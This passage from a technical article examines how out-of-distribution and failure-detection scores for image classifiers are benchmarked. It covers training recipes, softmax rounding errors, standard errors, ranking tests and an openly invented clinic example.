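Only the last meaning requires the full pretraining data to test. A tester without those data can collect images taken after training ended. These can't have been in the training set, though similar images may have been. Labeling inputs by whether the model's answer is wrong avoids much of the problem, and both Lin's and Zhou's teams evaluate their scores this way. Testers still have to publish the prompts, because a different list of classes produces different errors.

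A method that does well on one type of unfamiliar input may do poorly on another. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP with prompts did well on their unit tests but worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, despite promising results in earlier papers.

### What several datasets can show

How much it helps to test on more datasets depends on how researchers choose them. In the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 of 16 pairs of datasets. If the pairs were independent and the two scores equally good, the Mahalanobis score would win 12 or more about 4% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference, except that all 16 pairs share three training sets, so a quirk of one training set can affect several pairs at once. The pairs also aren't a random sample, so a hospital couldn't use even 16 wins to estimate how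 often the Mahalanobis score would win on its own scans.

SSB-hard has 49,000 images in OpenOOD and NINCO has 5,879, but more images of the same classes only make the result for those classes more precise. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't choose NINCO's classes at random, because there is no list to sample from that covers everything a classifier might encounter. They took 35 of the 64 classes from a collection of wildlife photographs, so the average mostly reflects how well a detector handles unfamiliar species.

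Random sampling is more realistic for covariate shift, where a user can often list the possible sources. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of OOD benchmarks for medical imaging, includes 503 tissue slides in ten domains. Suppose a company plans to install a classifier in 200 hospitals and wants to check that its detector works in all of them. If the detector fails in one hospital in five, a random sample of ten hospitals will include at least one failure about 90% of the time. Ten hospitals chosen because they already share their data may all use the same scanner, so a test on them could miss the problem.

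## What besides the method can decide the ranking?

Two research teams can compare the same scores on the same test images with the same metric and still rank them differently. They may have trained their classifiers differently, tuned some scores more than others, or computed the softmax at a different precision. The difference in performance between two scores may also be small enough to be due to chance.

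### Training recipes

Developers usually test a new detector on a network trained with one standard recipe. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) checked how much the results depend on that recipe. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Some recipes altered the training images heavily, some trained the network to resist attacks, and others used longer schedules and stronger regularization. The team ran 21 detectors on every network, with eight OOD test sets that ranged from unfamiliar animals to handwritten digits and plain synthetic images.

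They then measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The kind of OOD image explained 34%. The pairing of recipe and detector explained 21%, far more than either the recipe or the detector alone. This means a recipe that helps one detector often hurts another. Without the near-OOD images, which are hard for every detector, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

ReAct, which clips unusually large features, and SCALE, which rescales features, both depend on patterns that standard training produces. Strong regularization, such as CutMix, changes those patterns by compressing the features and narrowing the range of the maximum logits. ReAct and SCALE had their best or nearly best results on the standard network, probably because their developers had worked with networks like it. Gram, which uses correlations between features, had an average result only 1.7% worse than its result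 on the standard network.

SCALE still had the best mean rank across the 56 networks, while the softmax baseline ranked among the lower methods. But these ranks only measure how well each method detects outliers. Gram also ranked near the top, yet its average AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions on known classes was 50.0%, no better than guessing, compared with 84.8% for the softmax baseline.

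Krumpl and colleagues also tested the common belief that a more accurate classifier makes OOD detection easier. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2% (rank correlation 0.38), but fell slightly above that (−0.08). The fall is less certain than the rise, because the paper apparently counts every combination of network, detector and test set as a separate observation, although there are only 56 networks. It reports p-values far below 0.001 even for an overall correlation of 0.04, which would require thousands of observations.

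### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of network also matters for catching errors on known classes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. A group of vision transformers did best. One of them was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% accurate on the top 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach either accuracy however few images it accepted. Because ready-made networks differ in architecture, size and training, it is hard to tell from this comparison which of these made the difference.

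*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared a convolutional network trained from scratch with a fine-tuned, pretrained vision transformer on four datasets of small images. The table shows which scores were in the leading group for each network.

| Test | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
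|---|---|---|
| Errors on known classes | Softmax baseline, generalized entropy | Softmax baseline, generalized entropy and similar scores |
| Unseen classes, less similar | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

NNGuide compares an image's features with those of neighboring training images, fDBD with the decision boundary, and CTM with a typical example of each class. Kernel PCA error measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features reproduce the image's features. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that fine-tuning reshapes the transformer's features so that typical examples become less useful. They changed the architecture and the pretraining together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. The results do suggest that the ranking for detecting errors carries over between networks better than the ranking for detecting unseen classes.

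### Tuning and computing budgets

Many scores have settings to choose, such as the number of neighbors in KNN. Krumpl and colleagues chose them using held-out images from both known and unseen classes. The defaults usually suit the standard recipe, so they had good reason not to use them. But some detectors could adapt much more than others.

| Score | Settings tried |
|---|---|
| Generalized entropy | 42 |
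| ODIN | 8 |
| ASH, SCALE | 7 each |
| ReAct | 6 |
| KNN | 5 |
| Softmax baseline, Mahalanobis, Gram, NNGuide | None |

Tuning with OOD images fits a score to the kind of unfamiliar input in the validation data. This helps later only if new inputs are similar, and the softmax baseline can't benefit because it has no setting to adjust. Trying many settings also makes it more likely that one scores well by chance. If 42 settings are equally good and each validation AUROC has an independent random error of about 1 point, the best of them will look about 2.2 points better than it is. Testing the chosen setting on separate images removes this false gain, but choosing settings on the test set leaves it in the reported result. The number of settings didn't decide the ranking here, since NNGuide and Gram did well without any tuning.

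Tuning on known classes alone avoids the first problem but can leave very few errors to tune on. Jaeger and colleagues set aside 1,000 in-distribution images per dataset for tuning. They trained the vision transformer once at each of six learning rates and kept the one with the lowest validation AURC. The transformer was right on 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images, so it would have made only about 12 errors on the validation set, and chance could easily have decided between similar learning rates.

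This tuning also meant that the scores came from different classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline came from a transformer trained without dropout at a learning rate of 0.0003, while the Mahalanobis score came from one trained with dropout at a learning rate of 0.01. Choosing the training that suits each score best is defensible, but part of the difference in AURC may then come from the training rather than the scores.

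The metric used for tuning can also affect the ranking. When Traub and colleagues compared rankings by AURC and AUGRC, they chose the Deep Gamblers settings separately for each metric, so some of the changes in rank may be due to the different settings. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier tuned everything for AUGRC and warn that other scores might rank first under another metric.

Equal tuning should mean the same validation images, the same target metric and the same limit on computation. The number of settings can't be equal, because some scores have none. A limit of five training runs, for example, could allow one ensemble of five networks or five trials of the payoff that controls how readily Deep Gamblers abstains. Reporting results with default settings as well would show how much the tuning contributed.

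A fair comparison should also account for how much computation each method needs to make a prediction. Monte Carlo dropout took fifty passes per image in both FD-Shifts and the 2025 study, while the softmax baseline takes one. If dropout wins, a single larger network using the same amount of computation might have won too. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier did not measure computation or delay, and they acknowledge that a real-time limit could change the ranking.

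### When the softmax rounds to 1

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a softmax probability very close to 1 may round to exactly 1. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the gap between the logits. When d is large enough, 1 + e^−d rounds to 1. This happens at a gap of about 7.6 in the standard 16-bit format, 16.6 at 32 bits and 36.7 at 64 bits.

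Suppose two images have logit gaps of 18 and 30. Their softmax confidences fall short of 1 by about 1.5 in 100 million and 9 in 100 trillion. At 32 bits, both round to exactly 1, so the softmax baseline can no longer rank the images. If one prediction is correct and the other is wrong, AUROC counts the tie as half a correct ranking.

Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem after storing logits at 16 bits to save disk space, then found it also occurred at 32 bits, the usual precision. The table gives their results for the softmax baseline on ordinary test images.

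| Classifier and dataset | Rounded to 1 at 32 bits | Failure AUROC, 32 bits | Failure AUROC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.73% | 93.73% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 85.85% | 94.90% |
| Transformer, BREEDS | 52.6% | 88.88% | 94.35% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 90.10% | 90.29% |
| Transformer, tissue slides | 14.5% | 96.42% | 96.42% |

Rounding lowers the AUROC only when wrong predictions round to 1 as well as correct ones. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's AUROC fell by nine points. The AUROC counts a tie between a correct and a wrong prediction as half a correctly ranked pair, so at least 18% of these pairs must have been tied. That requires more than a fifth of the wrong predictions to have had a confidence of exactly 1.

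Numerical precision can reverse a comparison. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score has an AURC of 1.48 (multiplied by 1,000, lower is better). The softmax baseline has 0.95 at 64 bits but 3.48 at 32 bits. At the default 32 bits, the Mahalanobis score would therefore appear to cut the baseline's AURC by more than half, when the baseline is actually better.

To fix this with almost no extra computation, Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before applying the softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first. A temperature of 3 reduces gaps of 18 and 30 to 6 and 10, which give different softmax values in 32 bits. The conversion must use logits at their full precision, because it can't restore digits lost in 16-bit storage.

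### How much could be chance?

A failure AUROC of 94.9% sounds precise, but a very accurate classifier leaves few failures from which to estimate it. At 98.76% accuracy, 10,000 test images contain 124 failures. A formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the standard error, or the typical random error, from the AUROC and the number of cases. It is common in medicine. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, for example, used it to check whether 193 patients were enough to evaluate a blood test. With A for the AUROC, n₁ for the number of failures and n₀ for the number of correct predictions, the formula is:

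variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random failures both score below one random correct prediction. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one random failure scores below two random correct predictions. For A = 0.949, Q₁ is 0.90295, Q₂ is 0.92417 and A² is 0.90060.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.949 × 0.051 | 0.05 |
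| 123 × (0.90295 − 0.90060) | 0.29 |
| 9,875 × (0.92417 − 0.90060) | 232.7 |
| Sum | 233.1 |
| Sum divided by 124 × 9,876 | 0.00019 |
| Square root (standard error) | 0.0138 |

The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 92.2% to 97.6%. The CIFAR-10 test set in FD-Shifts has only 9,000 images, with about 112 failures, which raises the standard error to 1.45 points.

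Almost all of the variance comes from the term in the third line of the table, which shrinks only as the number of failures grows. Halving the standard error would take four times as many failures, or about 40,000 images. The convolutional network in FD-Shifts, with an accuracy of 94.4%, makes about 565 errors per 10,000 images, and its standard error is only 0.7 points. As classifiers become more accurate, comparing their confidence scores with the same precision requires larger test sets.

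The formula assumes a typical shape for the distribution of scores. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the actual scores, on forty results from a program for finding drug candidates. The two methods agreed closely, even though the curves were far from ideal. DeLong's method can be used when the scores are available, but the formula also works when a paper reports only accuracy, AUROC and the size of the test set.

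### Comparing two scores on the same images

When two scores each have a standard error of 1.4 points, a difference of 2 points between them may still be meaningful. If one test set happens to contain many mislabelled images, it lowers both AUROCs, and much of this shared error cancels when we subtract one from the other. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, give the variance of the difference as:

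variance of difference = variance 1 + variance 2 − 2 × covariance

If each AUROC has a standard error of 1.38 points, the difference between two AUROCs has a standard error of 1.95 points when they are measured on unrelated test sets. When they are measured on the same images and have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.87 points. A difference of 2 points is therefore 1.0 standard error in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

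Emir and colleagues calculated the sample sizes needed to compare diagnostic tests. For continuous scores, raising the correlation between two tests from 0.3 to 0.8 reduced the number of cases needed by 68%. But even the most favorable design needed 909 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 82%. They assumed groups of equal size, so the number doesn't apply directly to 124 failures among 10,000 images. Still, it suggests that a difference of a point or two on one highly accurate classifier needs careful testing.

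Pairing works best when both scores come from the same classifier, because both then have the same failures to detect. If a method changes the predictions, researchers can still compare AUGRC on the same images, but less of the error cancels.

### New images and new training runs

Researchers usually estimate chance by resampling the test images or by repeating the training.

| Repetition | What changes | What stays the same |
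|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | Which test images count, and how often | The trained network and the source of the images |
| Random seeds | The network's starting point and the order of the training images | The test images and the training recipe |
| New datasets or hospitals | The source of the images | Whatever the researchers keep fixed |

A bootstrap sample contains as many images as the test set, drawn from it at random, with each image returned before the next is drawn. Some images appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The spread of results over many samples estimates how much the result would vary with other test images from the same source.

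Training a method with several random seeds measures how much its score varies between training runs. If its AUROC has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.45 points from training. That average can still be wrong by more than a point because all five runs share the same 124 or so failures. Bootstrapping the results of a single network, even with thousands of samples, can't show whether retraining would reverse the ranking.

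The number of runs also limits how well a benchmark can estimate the variation between seeds. FD-Shifts used extra runs on the tissue slides because results there varied so much, but its two runs on BREEDS give almost no idea of the spread.

### Testing a whole ranking

A benchmark with 13 scores has 78 pairs to compare. If all the scores were equally good and we tested each pair at the 5% level, we would expect about four false differences. Holm's correction makes the tests stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/78, or 0.00064, the next smallest with 0.05/77, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

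Many researchers begin with the Friedman test, which ranks the methods within each block, such as a dataset or a network, and checks whether their average ranks differ more than expected by chance. Krumpl and colleagues obtained a test statistic of 468 for their 21 detectors, where about 20 would be expected if the detectors did not differ. This is strong evidence that some detectors rank better than others on these networks, but the test doesn't identify which ones. It also treats the 56 networks as independent, although more than a dozen come from the same type of adversarial training at different strengths.

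Claros Olivares and Brockmeier followed the Friedman test with pairwise tests and Holm's correction, then reported the leading group of scores with no statistically significant differences between them. This suits the evidence better than naming a single winner, because first place often depends on a tiny difference. But the scores in the group aren't necessarily equally good, since the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Their Friedman test also uses separate blocks for different metrics, so AURC and AUGRC results for the same predictions count as separate evidence even though they are closely related.

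### What 500 resamples can prove

Traub and colleagues also used their 500 bootstrap samples to check whether the rankings were stable. They compared every pair of scores across the samples using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test with Holm's correction. The Wilcoxon test ranks the 500 differences by size and checks whether those in favor of one score outweigh those in favor of the other. They found significant differences between most pairs and concluded that the rankings are stable.

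The signed-rank test assumes that the differences are independent, but all 500 come from resampling the same test images. Suppose score A is 0.2 points ahead of score B on the test set, and the difference has a standard error of 0.87 points, as in the paired example. B would be ahead in about 41% of the bootstrap samples, so we should hardly trust A's lead. Yet the average of 500 samples varies by only 0.87/√500, or 0.04 points. The signed-rank test therefore treats the lead as about five standard errors and gives a p-value below one in a million. Drawing 5,000 samples would make the p-value even smaller without adding any test images.

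The test can show that 500 samples are enough to settle the order for these test images, but not that new images would give the same order. Holm's correction doesn't help, because it corrects for the number of comparisons and not for reused data. The paper's main finding, that AURC and AUGRC can rank the same results differently, doesn't need this test. It is less certain which scores would change places on new images. Traub and colleagues advise caution in choosing a single best score from the rankings, because in a few cases a score with a worse average rank was significantly better in the pairwise test.

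Researchers can use the spread of the differences across bootstrap samples to judge whether method A's lead would hold on new images from the same source. The lead is weak if A is ahead in 59% of the samples, but would probably hold if A is ahead in 99.9%. With 78 pairs, Holm's strictest threshold is 0.064%, which 500 samples are too few to measure because each sample is 0.2% of the total. Researchers would need several thousand samples, and they should also resample the training runs if the claim covers retrained networks.

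For a claim about new datasets, each dataset should count once, and FD-Shifts has six. If two scores are equally good, the chance that a given one beats the other on all six is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. That is below 5% but far above 0.064%, the threshold after correcting for 78 pairs, so even winning on all six wouldn't be enough. A score would need to win on at least 11 datasets. A developer who decides in advance to test only whether a new score beats the softmax baseline makes only one comparison, so five wins out of five would be enough.

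## How can a benchmark show why a method works, and not only that it scores higher?

A new score that beats the softmax baseline on all five datasets in a benchmark probably has a real advantage on similar data. But a hospital with different data can't tell whether the advantage will carry over unless it knows what the score responds to. Developers can find this out by stating in advance which errors the score should catch and why, then running tests that could prove them wrong.

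### Predictions that can fail

A prediction about which score will work best has to start with what the score is for, because a score that suits one use may be wrong for another. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) compares out-of-distribution (OOD) scores by whether a detector's verdict on an input would stay the same with a different reference sample of familiar data. The same scores ranked in almost exactly the opposite order when they were used to detect misclassified inputs.

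It is also useful to predict which changes should not affect a score. A score for epistemic uncertainty should rise when a network has seen too little data. But predictive entropy, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, rises then too, so passing that test alone is weak evidence that a score isolates epistemic uncertainty. For this reason, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) wrote down four expected results before running two experiments in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*.

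| What changes | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer training images | Stays level | Rises |
| More training labels shuffled at random | Rises | Stays level |

In an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, mutual information passed both tests. It rose as the training set shrank, and its correlation with the accuracy lost to shuffled labels was only 0.015. Expected entropy rose with shuffled labels, as it should, but failed the other test. Its correlation with the accuracy lost to smaller training sets should have been close to zero, but its absolute value was 0.947.

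Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two parts are highly correlated across test images. These results qualify that finding, because a correlation between the parts can't show which of them, if either, responds to the wrong source. The kind of training also matters. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned an ensemble from a single pretrained network, as Mucsányi's team had done on ImageNet, each part responded to the wrong source with a correlation above 0.9.

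A pass mark based on correlation ignores the size of a change. A score that rises from 0.500 to 0.510 in step with accuracy has the same correlation as one that doubles. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) instead divides the percentage rise in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage rise in aleatoric uncertainty as label noise increases, and treats a ratio above 0.3 as substantial contamination. If noise raises expected entropy (aleatoric) by 50% and mutual information (epistemic) by 20%, the ratio is 0.4 and the method fails. Fixing the limit beforehand prevents a developer from deciding afterwards that 0.4 is good enough.

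In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) predicted that mutual information should fall as training data grow and rise as networks get larger, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. But larger networks had lower mutual information with every method and every amount of data they tried. They suspected that the networks in an ensemble don't represent the full range of networks that fit the data. To address this, they added a training penalty meant to keep epistemic uncertainty at its maximum when there are no data, and they report that both expected trends returned. Because the penalty targeted the suspected cause, this result is better evidence for their explanation than a higher AUROC would have been.

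The prediction itself may also be wrong. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble on CIFAR-10 rose with more data up to about a thousand training images, then fell. The rise may not be a flaw in the ensemble, since *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that in some settings more data from the same source never lowers mutual information and generally raises it. For example, if two explanations of the training data disagree only about meerkats, more photographs of apes and bears won't show which one is right. Developers should therefore state the assumptions behind a prediction, so that readers can judge whether a failure counts against the method or the assumptions.

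### Changing one thing at a time

Adding noise to test images makes them harder to read, but it also unintentionally makes them less like the training images. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) avoids the second change by including every noise level in the training set, so that noisy test images are still familiar. As predicted, aleatoric uncertainty rose with the noise and epistemic uncertainty generally stayed constant.

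Unfamiliarity can be increased in steps too. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, altered recordings of brain activity in ways that could happen in a hospital, such as using a wrong sampling rate or swapping electrodes. Each altered recording is paired with its original, so the two groups differ only in the alteration. A detector of unfamiliar input should do better as the alteration gets stronger. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for distinguishing altered from unaltered recordings when a network trained on 100 Hz recordings receives ones with higher sampling rates.

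| Score | 125 Hz | 150 Hz | 200 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 51.7 | 45.7 | 38.3 |
| Energy | 50.0 | 47.9 | 45.1 |
| Likelihood under a model of the data | 36.9 | 27.5 | 14.3 |
| SITN | 94.7 | 98.1 | 98.9 |

SITN, Bomatter and Gouk's own method, uses a generative model to turn each recording into noise and checks whether the result looks like the noise the model was trained with. Although they designed it themselves, it passes a test that the other methods fail. An AUROC of 38% means that the classifier tended to be more confident about the altered recordings than about the originals, and this gap grew as the alteration got stronger. Averaging over all alterations would hide this, because the softmax baseline reached 75% on one of them.

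Stepwise tests can also explain failures that look equal in a ranking. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested methods that predict a number with a 95% interval around it. Under the hardest shift, the 11 methods that always gave an interval captured the true value only 40% to 75% of the time. The ranks of the methods did not differ detectably, but the reasons for their failures did. Intervals from tree-based models stopped widening outside the range of the training data. Gaussian processes kept the true value inside by making the intervals too wide to be useful. Ensembles ranked their errors correctly but made the intervals too narrow. Rescaling the intervals might repair the ensembles, but it can't restore information that the tree-based models lack.

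### What a simple method would have achieved

A score can pass such tests and still be no better than a simpler one. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) compares uncertainty methods with a simple baseline for each of five tasks, on seven tabular datasets. The baseline is the highest predicted probability for the tasks that depend on the classifier's errors, and the average distance to the ten nearest training examples with the same label for the two that depend on unfamiliar data. The table shows the results for an ensemble of ten networks.

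| Task | Simple baseline | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring doubtful cases to an expert (F1 area) | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.947 |
| Detecting errors (AUROC) | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.748 |
| Detecting OOD records (AUROC) | 0.639 | 0.506 | 0.579 |
| Noticing that a whole dataset has shifted (accuracy) | 0.956 | 0.899 | 0.932 |
| Predicting the loss of performance (error, lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.092 |

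Across all the models, no uncertainty method clearly beat the baselines, and none exceeded 0.579 on OOD detection. Some of the ties were unavoidable because all seven datasets have two classes, so predictive entropy (the total uncertainty) gives the same ranking as the highest probability. The OOD results also depend on an odd choice of outliers. In one dataset, men's records were in-distribution and women's were OOD, although a classifier trained on men may be right about many women. Even so, a distance calculation that ignores the classifier detected unfamiliar records better than epistemic uncertainty did, and a developer who claims that epistemic uncertainty detects such records has to explain why.

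An upper bound shows how much a method could improve on the baseline. If the baseline has an AUROC of 80% and a new score reaches 84%, the new score closes a fifth of the gap to 100%. If no detector could exceed 88% with the same features, it closes half of the gap to that bound. The linear classifier that Li and colleagues trained on labelled examples of known and unseen classes gives a rough estimate of such a bound. The AUGRC of a perfect ranking is an exact bound for a given classifier.

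A method that combines two scores needs a different baseline, because adding anything to a score changes its ranking. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) adds random noise, instead of the second score, to a Mahalanobis score. Adding the real second score lowered the share of OOD images accepted in 22 of 24 cases, while adding noise lowered it in none.

### Which failures do two methods share?

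In the invented stream of 1,200 failures used earlier, detector A caught 630 and detector B caught 615. Suppose 400 of the failures they caught were the same. Together, they would then catch 630 + 615 − 400 = 845, far more than either does alone. You can't calculate this total from a ranking, or even from each detector's results by error type. The earlier counts for plain errors, corrupted images and unseen classes are consistent with any total from 795 to 1,140.

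Adding B to A also causes more false alarms. A and B each reject 910 of the 9,100 correct predictions, and if those rejections are independent, together they reject 1,729. Adding B catches 215 more failures but rejects 819 more correct predictions, about four for each extra failure. This is worthwhile if a missed failure is ten times as bad as a needless review, but not if it is only three times as bad. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) describes the same trade-off for detectors of AI-made images. A fair test would also loosen A's threshold until A alone rejects 1,729 correct predictions, then check whether it still catches fewer than 845 failures.

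Two scores should overlap less when they measure different things. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) gives this reason for combining three scores from one classifier. The first uses the size of the logits, the second measures how easily the predicted class would change, and the third checks whether the prediction stays the same when the image is flipped or cropped. The combination had a higher average AUROC than 15 other methods on adversarial images, but the attacks weren't designed to fool the detector.

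Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a similar idea on 14 small tabular datasets with two kinds of classifier, neither a neural network. They compared uncertainty scores with robustness scores, which measure how far one could alter the classifier before a prediction changed, regardless of how uncertain that prediction actually is. They judged each score by accuracy averaged over all rejection rates. With a naive Bayes classifier, a robustness score based on altering the classifier's individual parameters did best on 6 of the 14 datasets. When they trained on only 50 examples and corrupted a fifth of the feature values, it did best on 9, which fits their prediction that robustness helps most when uncertainty is hard to estimate.

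They then combined the two kinds of score by taking a weighted average of each input's two ranks, with weights chosen on the training data. In their 56 comparisons, the combination beat both of its parts in 15, tied with the better part in 26 and did worse than the better part in 15. They report that the combination wins in most cases, which counts ties as wins. Most ties arose because the tuning gave one score all the weight. On one dataset, it gave all the weight to the uncertainty score, when the best weighting would have put almost all of it on the robustness score.

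One result supports combining uncertainty and robustness scores. With naive Bayes, a second robustness score, which alters the classifier as a whole, did worse than the uncertainty score on 11 of 14 datasets, but the two combined did better than either alone on 8. A benchmark that ranked the two scores and dropped the weaker one would have missed this.

### One threshold, set in advance

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object that benchmarks treat each out-of-distribution dataset as a separate problem, often with its own threshold, whereas a deployed detector has one threshold for all inputs. They set this threshold to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and counted how many images from unseen classes were also accepted with ODIN and with SNGP, a network designed to respond to distance from the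 training data.

| Unseen-class images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: accepted | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| House numbers | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |

Half of the house-number images pass ODIN's threshold, even though its AUROC on them is 90%. A threshold chosen specifically for house numbers would let through only 18.5% of them, but it would also reject 18.5% of ordinary images.

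Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a metric, AUTC, to reward scores that leave a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It takes outlier scores between 0 and 1, plots both error rates against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves. Those areas have a simple meaning. The area under the false-alarm curve is the average score of familiar inputs, and the area under the other curve is 1 minus the average score of unfamiliar ones, so:

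AUTC = (1 − average score of unfamiliar inputs + average score of familiar inputs) / 2

If every familiar input scores 0.5 and every unfamiliar one 0.6, AUTC is 0.45, close to the 0.5 of a useless detector. Rescaling those scores to 0 and 1 gives a perfect AUTC of 0, although a suitable threshold would lead to the same decisions in both cases. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations, which makes it unsuitable for comparing, for example, probabilities with rescaled distances. Their advice to fix one threshold and report both error rates is more useful than the metric.

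Covariate shift can also make a threshold unreliable. Bomatter and Gouk chose thresholds on unaltered recordings, then added an altered copy of each test recording to the test set. Because the test set has as many altered recordings as unaltered ones, readers can calculate the results for the altered copies from the published totals.

| Detector | Unaltered: accepted | Unaltered: accuracy | Altered: accepted | Altered: accuracy |
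|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 54.5% |
| Softmax baseline | 88.1% | 83.8% | 90.3% | 55.2% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 0.5% | Too few to tell |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 0.5% | Too few to tell |

The softmax threshold accepted slightly more of the altered recordings than of the unaltered ones, even though the classifier did barely better than chance on the altered ones. SITN rejected nearly all the altered recordings but did little to catch mistakes on unaltered ones, so combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. But the alteration was severe, and rejecting nearly every altered recording helps only when the classifier fails on many of them.

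### A specimen report

The following invented report combines these parts for a classifier that sorts retinal photographs into "healthy" and "diabetic damage". The clinic wants to accept some results automatically, and its doctors can review 200 of every 1,000 photographs. The clinic will soon buy a new camera. The developers record these entries before testing.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | Should catch mistakes on photographs that human graders disagree about |
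| Distance score | Should catch mistakes caused by the new camera and should not respond to disagreement among graders |
| One-factor test | The same photographs with the new camera's color tint at five strengths |
| Refuting result | At any given strength, the distance score rejects correct and wrong predictions equally often |
| Thresholds | Each detector rejects 10% of correct predictions on held-out photographs from the current camera |

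The main table gives the share of predictions that each detector rejects. Its 95% intervals account for variation from the choice of test photographs, but not from retraining. "Both" rejects a photograph if either score flags it. Each score has a stricter limit than it does alone, so that the pair also rejects 10% of correct predictions.

| Photographs | Softmax baseline | Distance score | Both |
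|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, current camera (200) | 60% (53–67) | 25% (19–31) | 55% (48–62) |
| Mistakes, new camera (300) | 45% (39–51) | 70% (65–75) | 68% (63–73) |
| Other eye diseases (400) | 40% (35–45) | 55% (50–60) | 60% (55–65) |
| Correct, current camera (3,800) | 10% (9–11) | 10% (9–11) | 10% (9–11) |
| Correct, new camera (1,700) | 14% (12–16) | 45% (43–47) | 38% (36–40) |
| Blank photographs, as in NINCO's unit tests | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |

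As predicted, the distance score catches far more of the classifier's mistakes on images from the new camera than the softmax baseline does. But it also rejects 45% of the correct predictions, which means that much of what it detects is the change of camera rather than the mistakes.

The clinic expects 20 of every 1,000 photographs to show other eye diseases. It expects the classifier to be wrong on 5% of the rest with the current camera and 15% with the new one. When adding up the harm from mistakes, it counts a missed failure as 10 and a needless referral as 1.

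| Per 1,000 photographs | No detector | Softmax baseline | Distance score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current camera: missed failures | 69 | 32 | 46 | 30 |
| Current camera: needless referrals | 0 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Current camera: cost | 690 | 409 | 551 | 394 |
| New camera: missed failures | 167 | 93 | 53 | 55 |
| New camera: needless referrals | 0 | 117 | 375 | 317 |
| New camera: cost | 1,670 | 1,045 | 906 | 867 |
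| New camera: all referrals | 0 | 191 | 489 | 428 |

With the current camera, the pair beats the softmax baseline by so little that the intervals don't establish which is better, and the clinic could reasonably choose the simpler method. With the new camera, the pair has the lowest calculated cost but sends 428 photographs to doctors who can review only 200. Before using the pair with the new camera, the clinic would have to collect labelled photographs from that camera and set new thresholds. A single AUROC would not have shown how uncertain the ranking was, how many photographs doctors would have to review, or that the thresholds needed to change.

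### Expense, clutter and the missing winner

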